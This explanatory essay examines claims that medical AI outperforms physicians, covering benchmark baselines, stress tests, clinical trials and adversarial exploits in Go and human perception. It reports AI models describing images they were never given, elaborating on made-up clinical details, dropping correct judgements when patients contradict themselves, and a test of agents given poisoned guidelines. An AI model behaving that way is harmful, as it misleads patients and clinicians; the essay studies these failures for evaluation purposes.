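Microsoft first announced the system in June 2025 with a weaker human baseline. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the preprint of the *Science* paper, reported an average accuracy of 20% for the physicians and between 80% and 85.5% for MAI-DxO, depending on its settings. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians were 21 American and British doctors. All were generalists, and they could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI tools.

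| Comparison | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, no references (2025) | 20% | 80% | 60 | 4.0 |
| NEJM cases, no references (2026) | 22% | 83% | 61 | 3.8 |
| NEJM cases, with references (2026) | 36% | 83% | 47 | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 47% | 80% | 33 | 1.7 |

Allowing physicians to use references raised their score on the NEJM cases by 14 points, or nearly two-thirds. The ratio of MAI-DxO's score to theirs fell from 3.8 to 2.3, with no change to the AI system. The claim that MAI-DxO is "four times as accurate as doctors" therefore depends partly on barring the doctors from using references.

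*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of the preprint, defended the rule as a fair way to compare the AI with unaided human performance. That comparison is reasonable for a psychologist who wants to know how much physicians remember, but it is less useful to a hospital, whose physicians can look things up. It is also not obviously fair, since the language model was trained on a great deal of medical literature. The *Science* paper's baseline, in which physicians could use references, is better for most purposes.

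Some coverage still used the lower baseline. 박 (2026) explains both baselines in the text of *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, but the subheading says the system is 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio comes from the NEJM cases without references, and the ratio for the emergency cases is 1.7.

MAI-DxO's results also depend on its settings. The 2025 announcement said that the system diagnosed up to 85% of the cases and did so more cheaply than physicians, but no single setting did both. In the preprint, the most accurate setting ordered tests estimated to cost $7,184 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. A cheaper setting cost $2,396 per case and diagnosed 80% of the cases.

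Much of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel of five simulated doctors, at a cost of $7,850 per case. The panel therefore mainly saved money with o3, but it improved accuracy more for weaker models. The average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

### Generalists on specialists' cases

박 also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians in the comparison were internists or general practitioners, while in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this difficult. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raises the same point. A general practitioner who suspected a rare blood disorder would refer the patient to a haematologist, but the physicians in the test could not do that.

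King and Nori answered a version of this objection in 2025. They argued that no single physician can cover the whole range of NEJM cases, because generalists lack depth and specialists lack breadth, whereas an AI system can combine both. The argument is sound for physicians working alone. A cardiologist who had to diagnose all 304 cases without help might do no better than a generalist.

Patients need a physician suited to their own illness, not one who can diagnose everything. Microsoft could test how well such physicians do by sending each heart case to a cardiologist and each infection to an infectious disease specialist. These specialists would probably score well above 36%, but the published results don't show whether they would also beat 83%.

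The answer key also limits the comparison. The journal's cases have confirmed diagnoses only because somebody eventually reached them, usually a hospital team with plenty of time and tests. By the benchmark's scoring, those teams got 100%, so MAI-DxO can't score higher than they did. It can still beat individual physicians on these cases, and it may reach the answer sooner or with fewer tests than the teams did.

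MAI-DxO could also be compared with the experts whose diagnostic reasoning NEJM publishes with its cases. In a typical case, an invited expert reads the patient's history and test results and reasons towards a diagnosis before learning the answer. The comparison would need care, because these experts receive the findings all at once and don't have to choose the tests. It would still show how MAI-DxO compares with people the hospital considered suitable for each case.

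### Hard cases, solved cases and healthy patients

A journal publishes a case because it is instructive, which often means it puzzled the doctors who first saw it. Choosing cases this way can make an AI system look better than physicians even if the two are equally good. Suppose a group of doctors and a program would each diagnose 80% of 1,000 patients correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A journal then publishes only cases from the 200 patients the doctors misdiagnosed. The program would still diagnose about 80% of them correctly, or 160 patients. Other doctors would probably do much worse, because they have similar training and blind spots.

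The real effect must be smaller than in this example, because the journal also publishes cases for other reasons and programs find some of the same cases hard as doctors do. The emergency cases give some idea of its size. Physicians scored 11 points higher on them than on the NEJM cases with references, and MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower. The gap shrank from 47 points to 33, so hard cases explain part of the system's lead on the NEJM set, but probably not most of it. The two sets also differ in other ways, including how much detail the records contain.

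A language model may have memorised published NEJM cases, or discussions of them, during training. For the preprint, the researchers set aside the 56 most recent cases, many of which had appeared after the models' training data ended, and found similar accuracy on them. A model is much less likely to have seen the emergency cases, because they come from hospital records that researchers can obtain only after they complete training and sign an agreement.

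Neither set shows how often the system would find a disease in somebody who doesn't have one. Every NEJM patient was seriously ill, and the preprint acknowledges that without healthy patients or minor complaints it could not measure false alarms. An invented example shows why they matter. Of 1,000 patients with similar symptoms, 10 have a rare disease:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the disease in | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
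| False alarms among the other 990 | 5%, or about 50 | 1%, or about 10 |
| Share of its alarms that are right | 14% | 38% |

On a benchmark that includes only the ten sick patients, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. A clinic might well prefer B, since A would send about 40 more healthy people for further tests to find two more sick ones. The *Science* paper's emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but patients whose hospital records show a clear diagnosis still differ from people who see a family doctor because they feel tired.

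Microsoft's researchers have mostly replied to such criticism by improving the test. They added the references and the emergency cases between the preprint and the *Science* paper. They also count the cost of tests, which discourages a system from ordering everything but doesn't account for the harm a false alarm from a needless scan can do. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, Dominic King, who leads the company's health unit, contrasts the benchmark with multiple-choice exams, on which AI systems now get nearly everything right. King says no patient ever arrived "with a nice summary". The company next plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

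Microsoft called its 2025 announcement a path to medical superintelligence. The 2026 announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), has a similar name, though the test changed more. The results support the narrower claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated patients far more accurately than generalists who work alone, even when the generalists can consult textbooks and the internet.

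### "Superhuman" in a preprint's title

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, a model OpenAI had released that September. They gave it five kinds of task from earlier studies and compared its results with those already recorded for physicians and the older model GPT-4. Physicians graded most of the answers.

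| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis: answers with full marks, out of 80 | 78 | 47 | 28 (senior), 16 (in training) |
| Deciding on treatment and next steps in 5 cases: median score | 86% | 42% | 34% with usual resources, 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnosing 6 cases: median score | 97% | 92% | 74% with usual resources, 76% with GPT-4 |

The physicians in the last two rows could use their normal references, which makes this a stronger baseline than the one in Microsoft's first preprint. Giving them GPT-4 as well barely helped, and on the six diagnostic cases physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. A "physicians with AI" baseline therefore depends on how well the physicians use the AI. The case numbers are also small, and five treatment decisions can't represent the decisions physicians make in a year, however many physicians take part.

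o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78% of 143 NEJM cases and ranked it first in 52%. These figures don't contradict MAI-DxO's 83%, because the two tests gave the models different information, and MAI-DxO had to commit to one answer but could ask for more evidence first.

Other results do not fit the title well. When asked to name the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not overlook, o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or physicians in training. It was also no better than GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease is before and after a test. The title covers a physician's reasoning tasks in general, but "Superhuman performance on several written reasoning tasks" would have described the findings more accurately.

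Brodeur and colleagues later added a study of real emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess. They selected visits at random and asked the model and two senior internal medicine physicians to make diagnoses from the same records at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; after a physician's first examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning* reports that the model received only the information available at each point, and quotes Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, saying they "didn't pre-process the data at all". Other physicians graded all the answers without knowing which came from the model.

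This design avoids several weaknesses of the NEJM cases. Nobody chose the patients for being puzzling, and the records contained the gaps and irrelevant details that case reports edit out. But its human baseline is much smaller, with just two physicians. The Slop, a news site, reports that when patients arrived, the model was right or nearly right in 67% of 76 visits, and the two physicians in between 50% and 55%.

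If the results were independent, the model's 12-point lead over the better physician would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so it could be luck. The 17-point lead over the other would be just large enough to be statistically significant. Because all three diagnosed the same patients, comparing them patient by patient could be more precise. That comparison would still be weak evidence about physicians in general, since another pair might have scored 45% or 65%.

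These two physicians were not emergency physicians, and both worked from text without seeing the patient. An emergency doctor also has to find out first whether the patient has something that could kill them in the next few hours. Naming the eventual diagnosis can often wait. The full headline of *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) adds "in the ER", so readers could easily mistake this for a result about the doctors who were treating those patients.

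The paper appeared in *Science* at the end of April 2026. M3 Global Research gives its final title as "Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician". The title no longer included the word "superhuman", although the evidence was stronger than in December 2024, when the study had no emergency patients. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, says the model consistently outperformed physicians but recommends treating such systems as an aid until prospective studies have tested them.

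The evidence about ordinary patients is also narrow, because the emergency cases in the two *Science* papers come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft's benchmark takes them from MIMIC, a research database of the hospital's patients, and Brodeur and colleagues used 76 visits there. The hospital's patients, tests and style of notes may differ from those of a small rural hospital, where physicians have fewer specialists to call and an accurate second opinion could be more useful.

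## Stress tests and clinical trials of medical AI

MAI-DxO and o1-preview outscored physicians on cases whose wording and facts were fixed in advance. A stress test alters such cases, ideally in ways a competent doctor could handle, and measures how far a system's score falls. A clinical trial replaces written cases with real patients or users and measures what happens when they or their doctors use the system.

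### Changing the answer options

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

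| Model | Correct on the original questions | Correct on the altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a question should do equally well on both versions. But the altered version is harder even for a good reasoner. A test-taker can answer the original by recognising the right answer, but has to reject every other option in the altered version. If three wrong options remain, a doctor who correctly rejects each one 95% of the time, independently, rejects all three only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. No physicians took either version, so the study can't show whether the models' scores fell more than people's would.

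The differences between models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-4o's scores differed by five questions on the originals but by 24 on the altered versions. The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped the least. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models' scores may drop less.

### Removing or swapping the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested GPT-5 and five other models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short patient description with a medical image. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from *NEJM*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. Many of the questions can evidently be answered from the text alone.

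They then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. With the images removed, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each scored about 37%, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it refused to answer. A careful doctor would also refuse, so the lowest score on this test may reflect the safest behaviour.

Shuffling the answer options had little clear effect. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without the image and eight more with it, and changes that small could be mostly chance.

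Swapping the image had a larger effect. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the picture with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. This is better evidence of a weakness than the missing-image tests, because the models had everything they needed to answer. However, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may be harder to interpret. They give no clinician scores on the swapped versions, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to harder images.

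Newer models also keep most of their accuracy when the images are missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. That ratio somewhat exaggerates how much they learned from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if a model scores 80% with images and 60% without on five-option questions, where random guessing would score 20%, it keeps 75% of its accuracy but only (60 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 67%, of its lead over guessing.

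The models also tended to describe images that nobody had given them. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models visual questions from 20 fields with the images removed. All the models described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without expressing any doubt. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing scan, heart trace or skin photograph, it named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive a frightening diagnosis.

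Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned to exploit patterns in the questions, as earlier language models did on some sentence tests. So outscoring radiologists on this benchmark doesn't show that a system reads X-rays better than they do.

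### False details and confusing patients

Some stress tests remove an image to check whether a model detects that it is missing. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether models detect false information, in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. A model failed if it elaborated on the made-up detail as though it were real.

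Six models failed on 66% of the cases on average, and a prompt designed to discourage such errors reduced this to 44%. GPT-4o did best, failing on 53% of cases without the prompt and 23% with it. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which summarises a later test by the same research group, GPT-5 failed 65% of the time without a protective prompt and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 therefore looks worse than GPT-4o without such a prompt and much better with one.

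Physicians checked the 300 cases but didn't take the test. Doctors who had never heard of a laboratory test might look it up or ask whoever wrote the note, but some would probably accept it, particularly at the end of a long shift. The failure rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol have different consequences for a clinician who acts on them. They gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, then counted the mistakes and graded their severity.

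False claims also reach models through ordinary notes and social media. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which larger models tended to accept fewer of these claims, with some exceptions.

Real patients may contradict themselves or be too upset to give a clear account. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on such accounts. All four did equally well at recognising which problems were urgent, but emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's main index by 39%, from 6.53 to 3.98, the largest fall of the four. In 5 of 40 cases with contradictory information, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement while the other three kept theirs. Five cases are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely,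 but they show that a second model could have caught some of GPT-5's mistakes.

### The worst case without an opponent

A patient who gives a confusing account isn't trying to defeat the system, as KataGo's trained adversary was. The relevant worst case in medicine is therefore usually the patient group or situation that the system handles worst:

Worst(π) = min accuracy(π, *g*), over all patient groups or situations *g*

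This minimum matters even when it barely affects the average. If a program misses a disease in most patients with dark skin, its accuracy on everyone else doesn't help those patients.

Sometimes nobody has labelled the group that matters, a problem Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named hidden stratification in 2020. One of their examples was a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Given one random X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, the program gave the first a higher risk score 87% of the time overall, but 94% of the time for patients with a chest drain and 77% for those without one. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the program did worse on patients who still needed a diagnosis than on those whose doctors had already found the problem.

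Finding such groups takes a lot of data. If a group makes up 2% of the sick patients, a test with 1,000 sick patients includes only about 20 from that group. If a program detects the disease in 14 of them, or 70%, its true detection rate for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a program's true detection rate is 90% in each of 50 groups, and the tester has 20 sick patients from each. About two groups will show a rate of 75% or lower by chance. A tester who finds a weak group this way needs to check it on new patients before concluding that the weakness is real.

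A system can also do worst in medical emergencies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested its advice about how urgently a patient needs care, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The most dangerous failures were at the extremes of urgency. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so the rate for emergencies depends on a fairly small number of cases.

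In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a group at Macquarie University who argue that the triage failure rate depends heavily on the test's format and may not reflect how the service behaves in actual use. Kucharski is equally sceptical of good results. When OpenEvidence announced that its AI had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam, many people shared the score as evidence of the product's ability, although an exam is very different from actual use. The triage result is still a good reason to test emergencies separately, because strong results on ordinary complaints could hide a high failure rate in emergencies.

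Researchers can test how an AI system treats some groups by changing only the description of the patient. In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each case once with no label and once with each of 32 social or demographic labels, while keeping the medical facts the same. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's had. According to OwnYourAI's summary, GPT-5 flagged patients labeled LGBTQIA+ for mental health screening 100% of the time. An average over all the labels would miss this kind of error.

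Medicine does have some adversaries. Somebody might alter a scan to support an insurance claim, or learn which symptoms to report to get a prescription. An attacker could also tamper with the information a system looks up. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test of this threat, based on 500 hospital cases, in which each model had to choose the more trustworthy of two versions of a clinical guideline, one authentic and one altered by the researchers. That is probably easier than detecting tampering in practice, when a system may see only the altered version. Where people can profit from a failure, testers need to search for weaknesses as Wang and colleagues did in Go.

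### Breast screening in Sweden

A trial can measure whether a system helps patients even if researchers have not anticipated every way it could fail. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in 2021 and 2022 to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

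Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI-supported procedure found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, under the standard procedure. The share of women with a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI support.

Screening finds some tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers isn't automatically better. A more useful measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the researchers' preset condition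 for accepting the new procedure, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

These results are much stronger evidence of clinical benefit than McKinney and colleagues' comparison on old mammograms, because the program affected which women the radiologists recalled. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results support a claim about radiologists who use the program, not about the program alone. The two groups together also had only 175 interval cancers, which is enough to compare the two procedures overall but too few to rule out a serious weakness in a small subgroup of women.

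### Primary care in Nairobi

Language models have had fewer large tests with patients. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, studied an assistant called AI Consult during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The assistant, which used GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it found a problem. The clinician made every decision. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians had access to the assistant, and independent physicians then reviewed the records of a sample of visits.

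Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The effect on patients' health was less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a small benefit is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4.3% and 3.8%, a study would need about

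1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and 2.80² × (0.043 × 0.957 + 0.038 × 0.962) / 0.005² ≈ 24,000

patients in each group, which is more than Penda had. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o could catch mistakes that these clinicians would otherwise have made. It doesn't show that GPT-4o was a better clinician than they were, because a less skilled colleague who checks someone's work can also catch mistakes.

### When the public uses a chatbot

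Patients who consult a chatbot on their own have no clinician to filter its advice. Bean and colleagues studied this situation in a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, named conditions that could explain the symptoms, and decided what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

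| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others received the right suggestion but didn't adopt it. The models were old by the time the study appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users. But the models alone scored 60 percentage points higher at naming conditions than participants using them, which shows that a model's score can be a poor predictor of its usefulness to the public.

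Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results did not reliably predict how people would do. MAI-DxO's results also come from conversations with a language model, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would do with a frightened patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

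### Proposals for better tests

Some researchers want developers to test medical systems on realistic tasks before hospitals use them. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* article arguing that current benchmarks can't adequately evaluate medical superintelligence. The article calls for standardised tests that are built around clinical tasks and are as complex as real practice. Such tests would make it easier to compare systems from different companies. But developers can train for a standard test, and the resulting scores can be very misleading, as they were for the model that beat radiologists without seeing an X-ray.

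*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading how a system reaches its answer, including its reasoning, the safety of each step and its use of resources. Under this approach, a system that orders a risky and unnecessary biopsy before making the correct diagnosis should lose marks, even though it would get full marks on a test of final answers.

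## How much one exploit should change an assessment

When a stress test or a trained adversary finds a failure in a system that otherwise outperforms people, evaluators have to weigh that failure against the rest of the record. Kellin Pelrine's wins over top Go programs started a public argument about how to do this. In February 2023, the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took the strict view. The essay first described Go as "unsolved". After readers pointed out that "solved" already has a technical meaning for games, it was given a new title, which was no less contentious.

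### The argument from losing to a human

The reasoning behind the title has three steps:

1. If a human can reliably beat a system at a task, the system isn't superhuman at that task.
2. Pelrine can reliably beat the strongest Go programs.
3. The strongest Go programs are therefore not superhuman at Go.

The game results are not in doubt. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than the best human at about 128 playouts.

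Readers disagreed more about whether a human had really won the games. A critic of the title argued that a person had merely carried out a strategy that a training program had used a great deal of computing to discover. Someone defending the title answered that chess players prepare this way all the time. A player due to face Magnus Carlsen studies his games with an engine, and if it finds a flaw in one of his favourite openings, the player can use it to win. The player gets the credit, just as they would if the idea had come from a friend or from a book Carlsen hadn't read.

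The critic replied with a thought experiment in which someone trains a program to beat Carlsen by querying a simulation of him millions of times, and a person then uses the program's method against the real Carlsen. The critic thought it would be borderline whether that person had beaten him. The defender disagreed, because a player who gets no help during the game has to memorise something general and work out how to apply it in each new position. People call such things tactics or strategies when a human coach teaches them. But the defender accepted that if the simulation revealed that two odd opening moves would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess, because the trick is too simple, regardless of who found it or how.

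By that standard, Pelrine's wins count. The ring attack takes skill and works by capturing stones, which is a normal way to win at Go. The thought experiment raises a better objection, though. Nobody has ever searched for Carlsen's weaknesses with millions of queries, so judging KataGo by this exploit means using a test that no human champion has taken.

The definition in the first step is also open to dispute, because people don't apply it to each other. Most people would still call a chess champion the best player in the world if the champion kept losing to one awkward opponent but beat everyone else. Pelrine can reliably beat KataGo with the ring attack, but KataGo is stronger than Pelrine or any professional at ordinary Go. "Superhuman" can describe KataGo's strength at ordinary Go, as long as the speaker doesn't also mean that no human can beat it.

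### Searching for weaknesses in people

The defender of the title doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. No experiment has tested this on a champion, but researchers have tried automated searches for weaknesses in ordinary people.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a method much like the one that produced KataGo's adversary. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a task, then froze it and trained an adversary against the frozen network, because training directly against people would have taken too many slow interactions. They then tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

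In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary typically rewarded the target early. Once a person had settled on it, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the person was unlikely to choose that square, so those rewards mostly went unseen.

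The second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not how many there were of each. Even without access to people's responses, it raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials.

The third was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The investment was then tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts.

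These results show that an automated search can find exploits that work on people who took no part in the search. They probably understate what a direct search could achieve, because the adversary learned from an imperfect model of people. It steered the model to the target square 76.4% of the time, about six points more often than it steered people. But the tasks were simple, the stakes were a few cents, and a person who picks one square 70% of the time isn't necessarily making a bad mistake.

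Small, calculated changes to a picture that people barely notice can make an image-recognition network mistake a cat for a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes could also mislead people. They added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the human eye does, then calculated changes that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each.

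People made more errors on the altered pictures than on the originals. They also made more errors than when the same changes were added upside down, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. When neither of the two available answers was correct, people still chose the one the changes favoured at a rate above chance.

With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's extra processing may make people more robust, or that people with time to look may be just as vulnerable to other changes, which a search on these networks can't find because the networks lack that processing. Which explanation is right matters for the comparison with KataGo, whose adversary also won far fewer games against programs it hadn't trained on.

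Later work partly supports the second explanation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) calculated the changes on networks trained to resist such attacks. People saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Changes calculated on ordinary networks had almost no effect on their answers, but changes of the same size calculated on the resistant networks made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the changes targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changes still had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people as on the networks.

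People had seemed almost immune mainly because researchers were searching for weaknesses with a poor substitute for human vision. Searching with a better substitute revealed a much larger weakness, and there may be larger ones, since no one can run the search directly on a human brain.

When people have unlimited viewing time, the effects that researchers have found are small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes biased their choices by about 3 to 7 percentage points. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* tested whether people give adversarial images the same labels as networks do, and found that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of images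 and answers. That result counts against the idea that people and networks share the same weaknesses, but it doesn't show that people have none.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as an error. If a picture of a cat gains enough dog-like features, somebody who calls it a dog may not be wrong. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules decide who won.

The experiments undermine the assumption that an equally thorough search would find no weaknesses in people, but they don't show that an expert has a weakness as serious as KataGo's. Professionals have hours to think, unlike someone who glimpses a picture, and they rarely overlook that a huge group of stones is about to be captured. The best guess is that such a search would find ways to beat Carlsen more often, but none that a beginner could use.

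### Frozen programs and people who learn

Nobody could carry out the Carlsen experiment in practice. KataGo's adversary trained on roughly a million games, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 270 years for that many. Researchers can also copy a program, run the copies in parallel, show them any position and reset them after each game. A person gets tired, remembers the last game and starts to suspect a trick. Pelrine could use the same plan 15 times in a row because the program didn't learn from its losses.

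Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on what "fair" means. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a person and a program can differ in a contest: the information they receive, their ways of acting, their experience of the game, the knowledge others have supplied, computing power, emotions and common sense. Between two people, most of these differences count as skill. Spectators praise a player who calculates further or stays calmer, but may call the same advantage unfair when a machine has it.

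Removing an AI system's advantage over human players can change the result. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, beat two professionals in private matches when it could see the whole map at once, except for areas hidden from its own units and buildings. DeepMind then required it to move its view around the map, more as a human does, and it lost a public match to one of the same professionals. One match isn't enough to establish that the restriction caused the loss, but a claim about the first version doesn't automatically apply to the second.

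Canaan and colleagues also ask what help the human should get. Deep Blue's engineers prepared it specifically for Kasparov, so perhaps a human opponent should be able to study the program's games, or even its source code. In the extreme case, the human could use the program itself, and the same algorithm would choose every move for both sides. A strict critic could instead ban the machine's methods one by one as mere calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood person.

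The right conditions depend on the purpose of the comparison, since no set of conditions is neutral. Someone who runs a frozen copy of KataGo on a Go website needs to know how that copy does against people who can study it. The copy can't learn from a loss, which is a real disadvantage in that setting, and it would be odd to excuse it. A scientist who wants to know what KataGo has learned about Go should try to separate that knowledge from the limits of the test.

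*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) offers a method for that second purpose. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A system can know more or less than its performance suggests. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. In contrast, researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the right vocal tract for speech taught sign language to a chimpanzee. It learned some words but never the grammar, so the difference from human children appeared to be one of competence.

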